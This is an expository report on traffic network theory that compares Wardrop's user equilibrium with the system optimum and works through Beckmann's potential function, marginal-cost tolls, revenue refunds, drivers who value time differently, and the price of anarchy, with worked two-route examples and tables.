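# User equilibrium and system optimum in traffic networks: how the choice of benchmark decides what counts as efficient

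## The traffic model and Wardrop's two criteria

Drivers' route choices affect one another because a road slows down as more vehicles use it. A user equilibrium is a pattern of traffic in which no driver could arrive sooner by changing route while everyone else kept to theirs. A system optimum is a pattern that minimises the total time spent travelling. A planner who could assign every driver to a route, and cared only about that total, would choose it. The two patterns usually differ. Wardrop (1952) presented both to British road engineers in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, and transport planners have since used them to forecast traffic and to judge new roads, closures and tolls.

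Whether an equilibrium counts as efficient depends on the benchmark, the quantity used to judge it. The usual benchmark is total travel time. Others include the longest journey and several measures of flow, and an equilibrium can be efficient by one benchmark but not by another.

### Links, routes and drivers

The underlying model is deliberately simple. In their graduate textbook *Transportation Network Analysis*, Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025) place it at the end of a four-step forecast. Planners first estimate how many trips people will make, then where they will go, then whether they will drive or take the bus. In the last step, traffic assignment, they take the earlier results as given and estimate which roads the drivers will choose.

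A link is one stretch of road in one direction, typically between two junctions. A route is a chain of links from an origin to a destination. An origin–destination pair is a start point, an end point and the number of drivers who travel between them. The basic model keeps that number fixed however bad the traffic gets, although in reality some people would cancel the trip or take the subway. *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) describes versions of the model in which demand falls as journeys take longer. When demand is fixed, whatever minimises total travel time also minimises the average.

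Each link has a travel-time function, which gives the time needed to cross the link at a given flow, in vehicles per hour. The time never falls as flow rises. Planners most often use a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads, which with its default settings reads

t(x) = t₀ (1 + 0.15 (x/u)⁴)

where x is the flow, t₀ the time on an empty road and u the road's capacity. At capacity the journey takes 15% longer than on an empty road. At twice capacity it takes 3.4 times as long.

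In the model, the flow x on a link can be twice its capacity, although vehicles cannot actually pass a point at that rate. Boyles and colleagues explain in their textbook that x really stands for demand, the number of drivers who want to use the link during the period, and that the word "flow" is kept by tradition. In their example, 7,000 drivers choose between two routes in an hour. One takes 20 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 4,400 vehicles per hour; the other takes 10 minutes and has a capacity of 2,200. Travel times on the two routes are equal at 21.0 minutes, with 3,624 vehicles assigned to the second route, more than its capacity.

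Flow is also divisible in this model, like a fluid, so a link can carry 12.5 vehicles, and a single driver who switches route has no effect on anyone's travel time. This approximation makes the mathematics far easier, and its error is negligible on links that carry hundreds or thousands of vehicles an hour. The model's equilibrium is related to the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Correa and Stier-Moses cite a proof by Haurie and Marcotte that the Nash equilibrium of a network game with finitely many players approaches the equilibrium of the fluid model as the number of players grows.

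The model also assumes that every driver wants the fastest route and knows the travel times. Boyles and colleagues defend both assumptions for commuting, where people repeat a trip daily and learn from it, but would not for tourists driving around a national park in summer, who may care more about the view. According to *Network Models of Route Choice*, an article from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, modellers usually replace journey time with a "generalised cost", a weighted sum of time, distance and charges. The definitions below work the same way with generalised cost in place of time.

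The more serious weakness is that the model is static, so it treats the whole rush hour as one steady state. The first vehicles to reach a bottleneck hardly wait and later ones may wait a long time, but a travel-time function gives them all the same delay. Real queues also form upstream of a narrow stretch and can spill back onto other roads, whereas the function puts the delay on the narrow stretch itself. The static model's forecasts in minutes therefore deserve some suspicion. Dynamic models, which follow traffic through time, correct much of this, but they need more data, and many of them may have no equilibrium or several. The static model has exact definitions and computable answers, which are most of what a comparison of benchmarks requires.

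### What Wardrop asked

John Glen Wardrop worked at Britain's Road Research Laboratory and presented his paper to a meeting of civil engineers on 24 January 1952. The paper discusses route choice in less than five pages. Most of it covers how speeds vary along a road, how often drivers want to overtake, how long traffic signals delay them, and how many test runs a "before-and-after" study needs.

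Wardrop started from a practical problem. To judge a planned road improvement, an engineer has to estimate how traffic will divide between the new road and the existing ones. The usual method was to assume, rather arbitrarily, the speeds on the new road and then assign every vehicle to the quickest route. But speed depends on flow, so moving the traffic changes the speeds used in the estimate. Wardrop wanted to know how traffic would distribute itself over alternative routes, and also "whether the distribution adopted is the most efficient one".

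Wardrop proposed two criteria for how a single stream of traffic might divide among several routes. Under the first, "Equal Times", all the routes in use take equally long, and a single vehicle would take longer on any unused route. Under the second, "Minimum Average Time", the average journey time is as small as possible. Wardrop thought the first criterion "quite a likely one in practice", since traffic might well settle into a state in which no driver can shorten the journey by switching routes. Wardrop called the second criterion the most efficient in the sense that it minimizes vehicle-hours, the total travel time of all vehicles.

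That claim identifies only which criterion does best when the benchmark is vehicle-hours. It does not address whether vehicle-hours are the right thing to minimise, or how they are distributed among drivers.

The same paper describes a one-way system in the town of Slough that was a success if judged by speed but a failure if judged by journey time. Average speed on the affected routes rose by 10%, from 13.8 to 15.2 miles per hour. But drivers had to travel 21% further on average, so the average journey took 10% longer, rising from 1.88 to 2.06 minutes. A similar scheme at Holland Road in London raised speeds by 20% and cut journey times by 10%. Wardrop advised using journey times "in all cases for assessing gains or losses".

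### Forerunners and names

Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics*, trace the problem back before Wardrop to Kohl in 1841 and to the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. In 1920 Pigou used two roads between the same two points to argue that a well-chosen tax on one of them could improve on the split drivers choose for themselves. Knight (1924), in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost*, used the same example to rebut Pigou, and Correa and Stier-Moses credit Knight with calling the resulting traffic pattern an equilibrium. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, shows that Pigou used the roads to illustrate a mistaken claim about industries with rising costs, not to argue for road tolls, and that he dropped them from the second edition of his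 book. Wardrop's list of references includes neither Pigou nor Knight.

The present vocabulary came even later. Boyce and colleagues report that Dafermos and Sparrow introduced the terms "user-optimized" and "system-optimizing" in 1969 to make clear whose interest each of Wardrop's criteria serves.

### The definitions

Wardrop treated one origin and one destination in detail and only sketched the extension to a network. The general version needs a little notation. Let hᵣ be the flow on route r. An assignment is feasible if no hᵣ is negative and the route flows for each origin–destination pair add up to that pair's demand. The flow xₐ on link a is the sum of the flows on all routes that pass through it. The travel time cᵣ of route r is the sum of tₐ(xₐ) over the links that make it up. Then:

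- A feasible flow is a user equilibrium if, for every route r with hᵣ > 0, cᵣ ≤ cₛ for every other route s joining the same origin and destination.
- It is a system optimum if no feasible flow has a smaller total travel time, C = Σᵣ hᵣcᵣ = Σₐ xₐtₐ(xₐ).
- It is a min-max flow if no feasible flow has a smaller maximum travel time, M = max {cᵣ : hᵣ > 0}.

The two expressions for C add up the same hours, one by driver and the other by road. Dividing C by the total number of drivers gives the average journey time. M is the longest journey time of any driver in the network, so a slow route that nobody takes does not affect it.

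At a user equilibrium, all drivers with the same origin and destination have the same travel time. Travel times can differ between drivers with different origins or destinations, and someone from the outer suburbs will generally travel longer than someone who lives near the destination. The modern definition is slightly looser than Wardrop's 1952 wording because it allows unused routes to be as fast as the ones in use, whereas Wardrop required them to be strictly slower.

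User equilibrium is defined by comparing routes for one driver at a time. The definition includes no total or maximum for the whole flow, so there is no obvious reason why an equilibrium should score well on either C or M. The economists Martin Beckmann, Bartlett McGuire and Christopher Winsten proved in 1956 that an equilibrium exists whenever the travel-time functions are continuous and never fall as flow rises. Correa and Stier-Moses add that the travel times on the links are the same at every equilibrium, even where the flows differ, so one can speak of *the* travel time at equilibrium without specifying which equilibrium.

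### Two routes, worked through

For the calculations Wardrop used a particular travel-time function, which came from measurements. On the wider streets of central London, average running speed hardly changed while traffic was light and then fell roughly in a straight line as flow increased; on narrow streets it began to fall at once. Wardrop called the straightness "a convenient accident". If speed falls in a straight line, then journey time, which is length divided by speed, takes the form

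t = b/(1 − q/p)

Here q is the flow added to the traffic already on the route, b is the journey time before that flow is added, and p is the added flow at which speed would drop to zero. Journey time doubles when q reaches half of p and grows without limit as q approaches p.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles per hour travel from one point to another by either of two routes. Route 1 has b = 10 minutes, Route 2 has b = 20 minutes, and each has p = 1,000 vehicles per hour.

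For the user equilibrium, suppose both routes are in use and take the same time t. Rearranging the formula gives q = p(1 − b/t), so the flows are 1,000(1 − 10/t) and 1,000(1 − 20/t). They must add up to 1,000, so 2,000 − 30,000/t = 1,000 and t = 30 minutes. About 667 vehicles take Route 1 and 333 take Route 2.

The system optimum minimises q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ instead. Wardrop's reasoning was that, at the minimum, moving a tiny amount of flow from one route to the other must leave the total unchanged. The rate at which qt grows with q must therefore be the same on both routes. For this function the rate is b/(1 − q/p)², which gives the condition

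10/(1 − q₁/1,000)² = 20/(1 − q₂/1,000)²

Since the two flows add up to 1,000, 1 − q₁/1,000 equals q₂/1,000, and 1 − q₂/1,000 equals q₁/1,000. The condition simplifies to q₁ = √2 × q₂. About 586 vehicles use Route 1, which takes 24.1 minutes, and about 414 use Route 2, which takes 34.1 minutes. The average travel time is 28.3 minutes.

The table sets these two flows beside an even split.

| | Vehicles per hour, Route 1 / Route 2 | Minutes, Route 1 / Route 2 | Average journey | Longest journey |
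|---|---|---|---|---|
| User equilibrium | 667 / 333 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| System optimum | 586 / 414 | 24.1 / 34.1 | 28.3 | 34.1 |
| Even split | 500 / 500 | 20.0 / 40.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 |

Going from the equilibrium to the system optimum means moving about 81 vehicles an hour from Route 1 to Route 2. The average journey falls by 1.7 minutes, a little under 6%, while the longest journey grows by 4.1 minutes. The 586 drivers who stay on Route 1 each save 5.9 minutes. The other 414 each lose 4.1 minutes, including 333 who were already on Route 2 and are slowed by the added traffic. The total gains are about twice the total losses, so the average improves. Moving another 86 vehicles, to reach an even split, would eliminate the whole saving.

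If the benchmark is the longest journey, the ranking flips. Any departure from 667 and 333 puts more vehicles on one of the two routes and pushes its time above 30 minutes, so in this example the user equilibrium is also the min-max flow. (That does not carry over to every network.)

The gap between the two criteria depends on the amount of traffic. Below about 293 vehicles per hour, all drivers take Route 1 in both the user equilibrium and the system optimum. Between 293 and 500, Route 2 stays empty in the equilibrium because Route 1, though crowded, still takes less than 20 minutes, but in the system optimum some drivers take Route 2. Above 500, drivers use both routes under either criterion, but in different proportions. Wardrop plotted a hypothetical case with three routes and remarked that the advantage of the minimum-average method was "not very great in this case". That was a reasonable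 first impression of the size of the gap, but one hypothetical example could not establish how large it might be elsewhere.

### Only one of the two is an equilibrium

Wardrop used the word "equilibrium" only for his criterion of equal times. He offered minimum average time as an alternative way of distributing the traffic, and did not suggest that drivers would arrive at it. Yet people often describe both criteria as principles of equilibrium. *Wardrop Optimal Networks* (Kalampakas, 2024), for instance, introduces user equilibrium and system optimum as "two types of equilibria". Correa and Stier-Moses distinguish the two in their formulas, but at one point they describe the minimum-average criterion as users minimising the total travel time in the system, which users do not do.

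In the two-route example, a driver on Route 2 at the system optimum takes 34.1 minutes and can see that Route 1 takes 24.1. Switching saves the driver ten minutes, since one driver is too small to affect congestion. Every driver on Route 2 is in the same position, so some will switch, slowing Route 1 and speeding up Route 2 until about 81 vehicles an hour have moved over and both routes take 30 minutes. In light traffic the system optimum can also be an equilibrium, as it is here below 293 vehicles per hour, but only because no driver has a faster route to switch to.

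Something other than the drivers' own choices therefore has to maintain a system optimum. Boyce and colleagues describe the minimum-average criterion as the situation of "a central controller" who decides the routes, and a toll can also maintain the optimum by changing what each driver pays. Nagurney (2003), in *Influence of Beckmann, McGuire, and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, recalls a remark by the economist Tjalling Koopmans that completely regulated traffic, such as an army's truck convoys, could achieve a higher rate of flow through a network than individuals choosing for themselves. Convoy drivers stay on the slow road because they are ordered to. Without an order or a toll, the 414 drivers on Route 2 have no reason to accept the extra ten minutes.

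## Why self-interested route choice does not minimise total travel time

A user equilibrium minimises a quantity other than total travel time, and one that no driver has in mind. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten published it in their 1956 book, which grew out of a report for the RAND Corporation, as Nagurney recounts. Comparing this quantity with total travel time shows exactly where Wardrop's two criteria differ.

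### Two minimisation problems

Both problems choose among the same feasible flows. They differ only in what there is to minimise.

- User equilibrium: minimise B = Σₐ ∫₀^xₐ tₐ(s) ds
- System optimum: minimise C = Σₐ xₐtₐ(xₐ)

On a graph of a link's travel time against its flow, the link's term in Beckmann's function, B, is the area under the curve from zero to the present flow. Its term in the total travel time, C, is the area of the rectangle whose sides are the present flow and the present travel time. The two areas are equal only if the travel time has not risen with flow.

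Boyles and colleagues derive B by working backwards from the conditions that the solution has to meet. They need a function that grows at a rate equal to route r's travel time, cᵣ, as flow on that route increases. Integrating each link's travel time over that link's flow and adding the results gives such a function. A little extra flow on route r adds to the flow on every link of the route, so each link's term grows at the rate tₐ(xₐ), and these rates add up to cᵣ. Integrating each route's time over its own flow doesn't work, because routes share links and the time on one route depends on the flow on others.

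If a flow minimises B, moving a tiny amount of flow ε from a used route r to another route s between the same two points cannot reduce B. The move changes B by about ε(cₛ − cᵣ), so cᵣ ≤ cₛ. This holds for every used route and every alternative to it, which is the definition of user equilibrium. The converse also holds because travel times never fall as flow rises. This makes B convex (bowl-shaped, perhaps with a flat bottom), and a point on a convex function that no small shift can improve is a global minimum. The flows that minimise B are therefore exactly the user equilibria.

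Beckmann's function also shows why an equilibrium exists when travel times are continuous: a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of flows has a minimum somewhere. The reason why all equilibria share the same link travel times is nearly as short. Let x and y be the link flows at two equilibria. If the travel times stayed frozen at their values under x, every driver would already be on a fastest route, and rearranging the traffic into y could not reduce the total. So Σₐ tₐ(xₐ)(yₐ − xₐ) ≥ 0, and the same holds with x and y swapped. Adding the two inequalities gives

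Σₐ [tₐ(xₐ) − tₐ(yₐ)](xₐ − yₐ) ≤ 0

No term in this sum can be negative, because a link's travel time never falls as its flow rises. Every term is therefore zero, and each link has the same travel time in both equilibria. If travel times strictly increase with flow, the link flows are also the same.

Different route flows can produce the same link flows. In an example from the textbook by Boyles and colleagues, flows of 20, 10, 20 and 10 vehicles on four routes put the same traffic on each link as flows of 30, 0, 10 and 20. Total travel time is the same in both cases, but the difference matters to a planner who wants to know which neighbourhoods a congested link serves. In one network, Boyles and colleagues count over 90 million degrees of freedom in choosing the route flows.

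B also requires each link's travel time to depend only on that link's flow. Nagurney describes how Stella Dafermos extended the construction to links that slow each other down, provided the effect is symmetric. A side road that gives way to a main road presumably breaks this symmetry. For such networks, researchers work directly with the frozen-times inequality above, and there may be no function for the equilibrium to minimise.

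### An objective nobody chose

Boyles and colleagues concede that B, a sum of integrals of travel times, has no obvious physical meaning, and they offer an analogy with potential energy. In the analogy, each route repels drivers with a force equal to its travel time, so moving a driver from a slower route to a faster one lowers the energy, and traffic settles where the energy is lowest. They stress that no such force exists. The analogy helps explain why traffic would settle where B is smallest, but it gives no reason to prefer that outcome or to treat B as a measure of what drivers collectively want.

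Another way to understand B is to imagine that drivers join a link one at a time, and that each keeps the travel time they found on joining, however many others follow. B is the total of those times. It leaves out the delay that later arrivals cause to earlier ones, but on a real road everyone feels that delay.

Wardrop's two routes, with 1,000 vehicles an hour, show how far apart the two measures can be.

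| | Beckmann's function (vehicle-minutes) | Total travel time (vehicle-minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| User equilibrium | 19,095 | 30,000 |
| System optimum | 19,510 | 28,284 |
| Even split | 20,794 | 30,000 |

Total travel time is exactly the same at the equilibrium and the even split, yet B is 9% higher for the even split. The system optimum has a lower total travel time than the equilibrium, but its B is 2% higher. The equilibrium is therefore optimal in the sense that it minimises B, but nobody chose B as an objective, and it would be a poor guide to policy.

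### Marginal cost and the delay to others

Suppose x vehicles an hour use a link and one more joins them. The newcomer spends t(x) on the link. The newcomer also slows it slightly, by about t′(x), and all x of the others bear that. The total therefore rises by

t(x) + x·t′(x)

The link's marginal cost is t(x) + x·t′(x), the derivative of x·t(x), the link's term in C. Drivers experience t(x) but ignore x·t′(x), the delay they add for others on the link. Economists call this delay a congestion externality because it falls on people who had no say in the driver's decision.

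The delay a driver adds to other people's journeys can easily exceed the driver's own travel time. Suppose a road follows the Bureau of Public Roads formula and takes 10 minutes to drive when empty. When traffic is at capacity, a driver takes 11.5 minutes and adds a total of 6 minutes to other drivers' journeys. At twice capacity, the driver takes 34 minutes and adds 96.

At the user equilibrium on Wardrop's two routes, every journey takes 30 minutes. But each driver on Route 1 adds 60 minutes to the other drivers' total travel time, while each driver on Route 2 adds only 15. Moving one driver from Route 1 to Route 2 would therefore save the others 45 minutes in total and barely change that driver's own journey time. Drivers don't switch because doing so wouldn't shorten their own journeys.

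Wardrop's condition for the optimum on two routes was, in these terms, that their marginal costs be equal. The argument that gave the equilibrium conditions extends it to any network: at a system optimum, all the routes in use between the same two points have the same marginal cost, and no unused route has a lower one. Put differently, since the integral of t(s) + s·t′(s) from 0 to x is exactly x·t(x), C is what Beckmann's function becomes when marginal costs replace travel times. A system optimum is a user equilibrium among drivers who count the delay they cause as if it were their own. (For the condition to guarantee an optimum, x·t(x) must be convex. It is for the Bureau of Public Roads formula, and for any travel-time function that is itself convex.)

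Conversely, Wu and Möhring (2021) note in *A sensitivity analysis of the PoA in non-atomic congestion games* that a user equilibrium is a system optimum for a different set of travel times. Each link's new travel time is (1/x)∫₀ˣ t(s) ds, the average of its original travel times at all flows from zero up to the present flow x. In practice, any program that computes equilibria can also compute optima after a change to the travel-time functions.

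### Pigou's two roads

In the standard modern version of Pigou's example, one unit of traffic travels from one town to another by either of two roads. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, so it takes an hour only if everyone uses it.

Suppose a short road takes x hours when a fraction x of drivers use it, and the other road always takes one hour. Whenever x is less than 1, the short road is faster, so drivers keep switching to it until all of them use it and the average journey takes one hour. A planner would instead minimise the average travel time, x·x + (1 − x)·1, whose derivative, 2x − 1, is zero at x = 1/2. Half the drivers then take half an hour and the other half take an hour, so the average is 3/4 of an hour.

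No driver takes longer at this optimum than at equilibrium, whereas on Wardrop's routes some drivers take longer so that the rest can save time. Drivers on the long road still take an hour, and everyone else saves 30 minutes. The longest journey is an hour in both flows, so the optimum is no better by that measure. The average travel time at equilibrium is 4/3 of the average at the optimum, which is the highest ratio possible when each road's travel time is an affine function of its traffic.

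When everyone takes the short road, one more driver there adds two hours to total travel time, one of their own and one spread over the other drivers. A driver on the long road adds only one. Switching to the long road would therefore save an hour in total, but drivers stay on the short road because the saving would go entirely to other people. Once a few drivers have switched, the short road takes slightly less than an hour, so they would do better to go back.

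The loss can be smaller. In an example from Boyles and colleagues, 30 vehicles choose between a road that always takes 50 minutes and one that takes 45 + x minutes, where x is the number of vehicles using it. Five vehicles take the second road at equilibrium and 2.5 at the optimum, which lowers the average travel time from 50 minutes to 49.8.

### When the equilibrium is already optimal

The two flows coincide if ignoring the delay to others does not change which routes look best. Wu and Möhring mention one such case, a network in which every link's travel time is a monomial of the same degree β, tₐ(x) = kₐx^β, where the constant kₐ may differ between links. Each link then contributes kₐx^(β+1) to C and kₐx^(β+1)/(β + 1) to B. So C = (β + 1)B for every feasible flow, and any flow that minimises one also minimises the other.

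Each link's marginal cost is β + 1 times its travel time, so ranking routes by marginal cost gives the same order as ranking them by travel time. For example, if two roads have travel times of x and 2x, where x is the traffic on each road, two-thirds of drivers choose the first, and a planner minimising total travel time would assign the same share to it.

The result requires the same degree on every road. Pigou's two roads have monomial travel times of degree 0 and 1, and their equilibrium is as inefficient as any with affine travel times. The result also fails because real roads take some time to travel even when empty. If t(x) = t₀ + kx^β, an extra driver adds t₀ + (β + 1)kx^β to total travel time. The fixed time is counted once and the congestion delay β + 1 times, or five times with the usual fourth power. Drivers count each only once when choosing a route, so they give too much weight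 to its fixed time and too little to its congestion.

The user-equilibrium and system-optimum flows also coincide if there is only one route, if the competing roads are identical, or, as on Wardrop's two routes, if traffic is light enough.

### Marginal-cost tolls

If the trouble is that drivers ignore x·t′(x), a toll can make them pay it. The rule is to charge on each link the value of x·t′(x) at the system optimum. On Pigou's roads, assuming for now that all drivers put the same price on their time, it works like this:

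1. The optimum puts half the traffic on the short road.
2. The short road's travel time rises at the rate t′ = 1, so the delay to others is 1/2 × 1, or half an hour. On the long road it is zero.
3. The authority charges half an hour's worth of money on the short road and nothing on the long one.
4. Drivers now compare x + 1/2 with 1. The short road is the better deal while x is below 1/2 and the worse one above it, so traffic settles at 1/2.

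In the general case, time plus toll on each link equals marginal cost at the optimum. Every route in use has the lowest marginal cost available, so nobody can do better by switching. Nagurney says that Beckmann and his co-authors saw such tolls as a way to get the best use out of a network rather than to pay for building it.

If the number of drivers is fixed, only the differences between routes affect their choices, so many sets of tolls lead to the same flow. On Wardrop's two routes, the rule gives tolls worth 34.1 minutes on Route 1 and 24.1 minutes on Route 2. A toll worth ten minutes on Route 1 alone would have the same effect on traffic.

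### Who keeps the money

With a toll on Pigou's short road, drivers who use it spend half an hour travelling and pay a toll worth another half hour to them. Drivers on the long road spend an hour. Everyone bears the equivalent of an hour, as they did before the toll. Average travel time has fallen by a quarter of an hour, but the toll collector receives the full value of that saving.

If the toll revenue is returned in equal payments to all drivers, whichever road they take, each receives the equivalent of a quarter of an hour, and the payment does not affect their choice of road. Everyone's net cost is then 3/4 of an hour. On Wardrop's routes, with full marginal-cost tolls and no refund, time plus toll comes to 58.3 minutes for every driver, compared with 30 minutes without tolls.

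Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, proved that marginal-cost tolls never reduce time plus toll in a single-pair network with affine travel times. If a link's travel time is a + bx, its marginal cost is a + 2bx. When every flow in the untolled equilibrium is halved, the marginal cost on each link therefore equals the travel time at full flow. Half the traffic with tolls then bears the same time plus toll per driver as all the traffic did without them, and restoring the other half cannot lower it. The proof extends to travel times with a power of x in place of x, provided the power is the same on every link, and so covers the Bureau of Public Roads formula. Cole and colleagues also found networks where marginal-cost tolls help even without refunds, but the travel times there resemble steps, and they call the example contrived.

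Other tolls can do better than marginal-cost tolls by this stricter measure, but when travel times are affine, no tolls can do better than closing a well-chosen set of links. The case for marginal-cost tolls therefore depends on how the revenue is used. That case holds if the revenue pays for something drivers value as much as the cash, but a "toll" that takes the form of a wait at a barrier raises no revenue to return to them.

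### Optional fees

Compulsory tolls are unpopular, and Li, Skopalik and Uetz (2026), in *Selfish routing games with priority lanes*, asked whether a voluntary charge could work as well. In their model, every link offers a free regular service and a paid priority one. Drivers who pay go first, and the others wait for them as well as for each other. When travel times are affine and the fee on each link equals the delay a driver imposes on others at the system optimum, every equilibrium minimises total travel time.

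It seems questionable how voluntary this is. On Pigou's roads the fee would again equal the value of half an hour, and at equilibrium everyone on the short road would pay it. A driver who refused would wait behind everyone who had paid and take a full hour, which would leave them exactly as well off as if they had paid.

The fees also have to differ between links. Li and colleagues construct networks of parallel routes, some with one link and others with very many, on which even the best uniform fee leaves total travel time close to 4/3 of the minimum. A fee that suits some links is far too high or too low for the others.

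### Tolls when demand is uncertain

The marginal-cost toll is calculated for a particular amount of traffic. In *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls*, Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini (2017) show what happens on Pigou's roads if the forecast is wrong. An authority that expects a quarter of a unit of traffic sets the toll on the short road at 1/4. If a full unit arrives, three-quarters of it takes the short road, and total travel time is 13/16 instead of the minimum of 3/4. On other networks, tolls set for the wrong demand can make total travel time higher than it would be without tolls.

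A toll of 1/2 on the short road, however, is right for any amount of traffic. When total traffic is half a unit or less, everyone should take the short road, and the toll is too small to make anyone switch. With more traffic than that, the toll keeps the flow on the short road at exactly 1/2.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that fixed tolls can produce the system optimum at every level of demand whenever all travel times have the form t₀ + kx^β with the same β. Suppose the authority pays drivers a subsidy on every link worth β/(β + 1) of the link's empty travel time. Drivers then minimise t₀/(β + 1) + kx^β, which is the marginal cost divided by β + 1 at any flow, so their choices produce the system optimum at any demand. Adding the same charge to all the routes between two points changes nobody's choice, and in many networks this turns the subsidies into ordinary tolls. For two parallel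 roads that take 20 and 10 minutes when empty, with β = 4, the usual value, the required toll is equivalent to 8 minutes on the 10-minute road. For any travel-time function of another form, there is a pair of parallel roads on which no fixed toll works at every demand.

*Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (Paul, Williams and colleagues, 2026) keeps marginal-cost tolls fixed at their values for a base level of demand and adds a surcharge computed mainly from the shape of the network. The surcharge falls on links that connect well-connected junctions and have few short detours around them. In tests on eight real networks under shifted demand, it brought the flow on bottleneck links up to 29% closer to the optimal level, but changed the worst-case total travel time by less than 0.25%. Its benefit is therefore substantial when measured by bottleneck flows but negligible when measured by total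 travel time. The tests also used Bureau of Public Roads travel-time functions. If the power in these functions is the same on every link, fixed tolls that are optimal at every level of demand already exist, though some might have to be negative.

### When drivers value time differently

The analysis so far assumes that an hour is worth the same to everybody. If drivers value time differently, minimising total travel time and minimising the total cost of travel time are different goals. Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2021), in *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes*, use the second, multiplying each driver's time by what that driver would pay to save an hour. The corresponding toll on a link is x·t′(x) times the average value of time among its users.

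Suppose that on Pigou's roads three-quarters of the drivers value an hour at $10 and the rest at $20. A toll of $5 on the short road minimises total travel time, and a toll of $6.25 minimises the total dollar cost of that time. In the table, each toll's revenue goes back to all drivers in equal shares.

| | No toll | $5 toll | $6.25 toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic on the short road | 1 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
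| Average journey (minutes) | 60.0 | 45.0 | 45.9 |
| Average cost of time | $12.50 | $8.75 | $8.59 |
| Net cost to a $10 driver before refund | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Net cost to a $20 driver before refund | $20.00 | $15.00 | $13.75 |
| Net cost to a $10 driver after refund | $10.00 | $7.50 | $7.66 |
| Net cost to a $20 driver after refund | $20.00 | $12.50 | $11.41 |

The higher toll makes the average journey almost a minute longer, but it is better by the money benchmark because it clears the short road for the drivers who would pay most to use it. Drivers who value their time less would prefer the lower toll. Without a refund, they gain nothing from either toll, and the whole benefit goes to the others. People who value their time highly often have high incomes, which is why tolls are often said to favour the rich.

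Jalota and colleagues prove that tolls combined with refunds can lower the total cost of travel time, leave every group of drivers better off than with no tolls, and not increase inequality of wealth. However, the refunds may differ between groups, and the authority has to know each group's income, value of time, origin and destination. Jalota and colleagues present the result as a theoretical limit on what is possible.

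Many sets of tolls can minimise total travel time, so even an authority that cares only about total time must choose among them. *Congestion Pricing for Efficiency and Equity (2024)* applies this to the San Francisco Bay Area, where such tolls affect people differently depending on their value of time and destination. The study chooses among them by weighing the average change in travellers' costs against the largest disparity between groups. Minimising the disparity alone could mean charging everyone far too much.

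Drivers may also differ in how much they value the trip, and some may then stay at home. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations (2026)* has an example with a single road whose travel time equals its flow, and people whose values for the trip are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With no toll, half of them travel. A toll equal to the delay each driver causes others reduces this to the third who value the trip most, which maximises the total value of the trips minus the total time they take. Total travel time alone would be a useless target here, because minimising it would mean keeping everyone at home.

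## How much total travel time is lost at equilibrium

The price of anarchy for total travel time is the total at user equilibrium divided by the smallest total of any feasible flow. A value of 1 means a planner could not reduce the total. The ratio is 30,000/28,284, or about 1.06, on Wardrop's two routes with 1,000 vehicles an hour, and 4/3 on Pigou's two roads.

The ratio is defined only relative to a benchmark. In both of these examples, it is exactly 1 if the benchmark is the longest journey. Roughgarden (2007) notes in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* that the definition requires an objective function, and he takes total travel time as the usual one. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou, the computer scientists who introduced the ratio, used the expected load on the busiest link instead.

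The denominator must also be the best achievable value of the same benchmark, or the ratio can fall below 1. On Wardrop's routes, the longest journey is 30 minutes at equilibrium and 34.1 at the system optimum, a ratio of 0.88. *Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* (2026) defines a separate "congestion ratio" to compare congestion in the two flows and reserves "price of anarchy" for the ratio of total costs, which can never be less than 1.

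Even a total can be ambiguous if drivers differ. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) simulated 14,178 trips in Zurich under a range of tolls, and the toll at which the ratio peaked depended on how comparable the analyst assumed different groups' costs to be. From here on, this report counts a minute equally for every driver.

### The 4/3 bound for affine travel times

Roughgarden and Tardos proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001) that no network with affine travel times has a higher ratio than Pigou's 4/3. Later authors found a much shorter proof.

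Let x be the link flows at equilibrium and y the link flows of any other feasible assignment, such as the system optimum. By the frozen-times inequality from the previous section, switching to y could not reduce the total if travel times stayed at their equilibrium values:

Σₐ xₐtₐ(xₐ) ≤ Σₐ yₐtₐ(xₐ)

The left side is C(x), the total travel time at equilibrium. The right side charges the drivers in y the wrong travel times, tₐ(xₐ) instead of tₐ(yₐ). Correcting for that gives

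C(x) ≤ C(y) + Σₐ yₐ[tₐ(xₐ) − tₐ(yₐ)]

It remains to limit the correction. On a link with t(x) = a + bx, it equals b·y(x − y). The product y(x − y) is largest when y is half of x, where it equals x²/4. So the correction is at most bx²/4, which is at most a quarter of x·t(x), the link's share of C(x). Adding up the links gives C(x) ≤ C(y) + C(x)/4, and therefore

C(x) ≤ (4/3)·C(y)

On Pigou's roads, every step holds with equality. The optimum halves the equilibrium flow on the short road, which maximizes y(x − y), and that road has no fixed travel time to lower the share of time lost.

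With affine travel times, a planner with complete control could save at most a quarter of the time drivers spend. The same limit holds for any concave travel-time function, one that rises more and more slowly as flow increases. On real roads, however, travel time tends to rise more and more quickly as flow increases.

### Steeper travel-time functions

Suppose Pigou's short road takes xᵖ hours instead of x. As before, everyone uses it at equilibrium and the average journey is an hour. But if p is large, moving a few drivers to the other road removes most of the delay. Each additional driver on the short road adds (p + 1)xᵖ hours to the total travel time there, and a planner keeps adding drivers until this reaches one hour. The short road then takes only 1/(p + 1) of an hour.

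| Power p | Share on the short road at the optimum | Average journey at the optimum (minutes) | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 45.0 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 57.7% | 36.9 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 31.7 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 66.9% | 27.9 | 2.151 |
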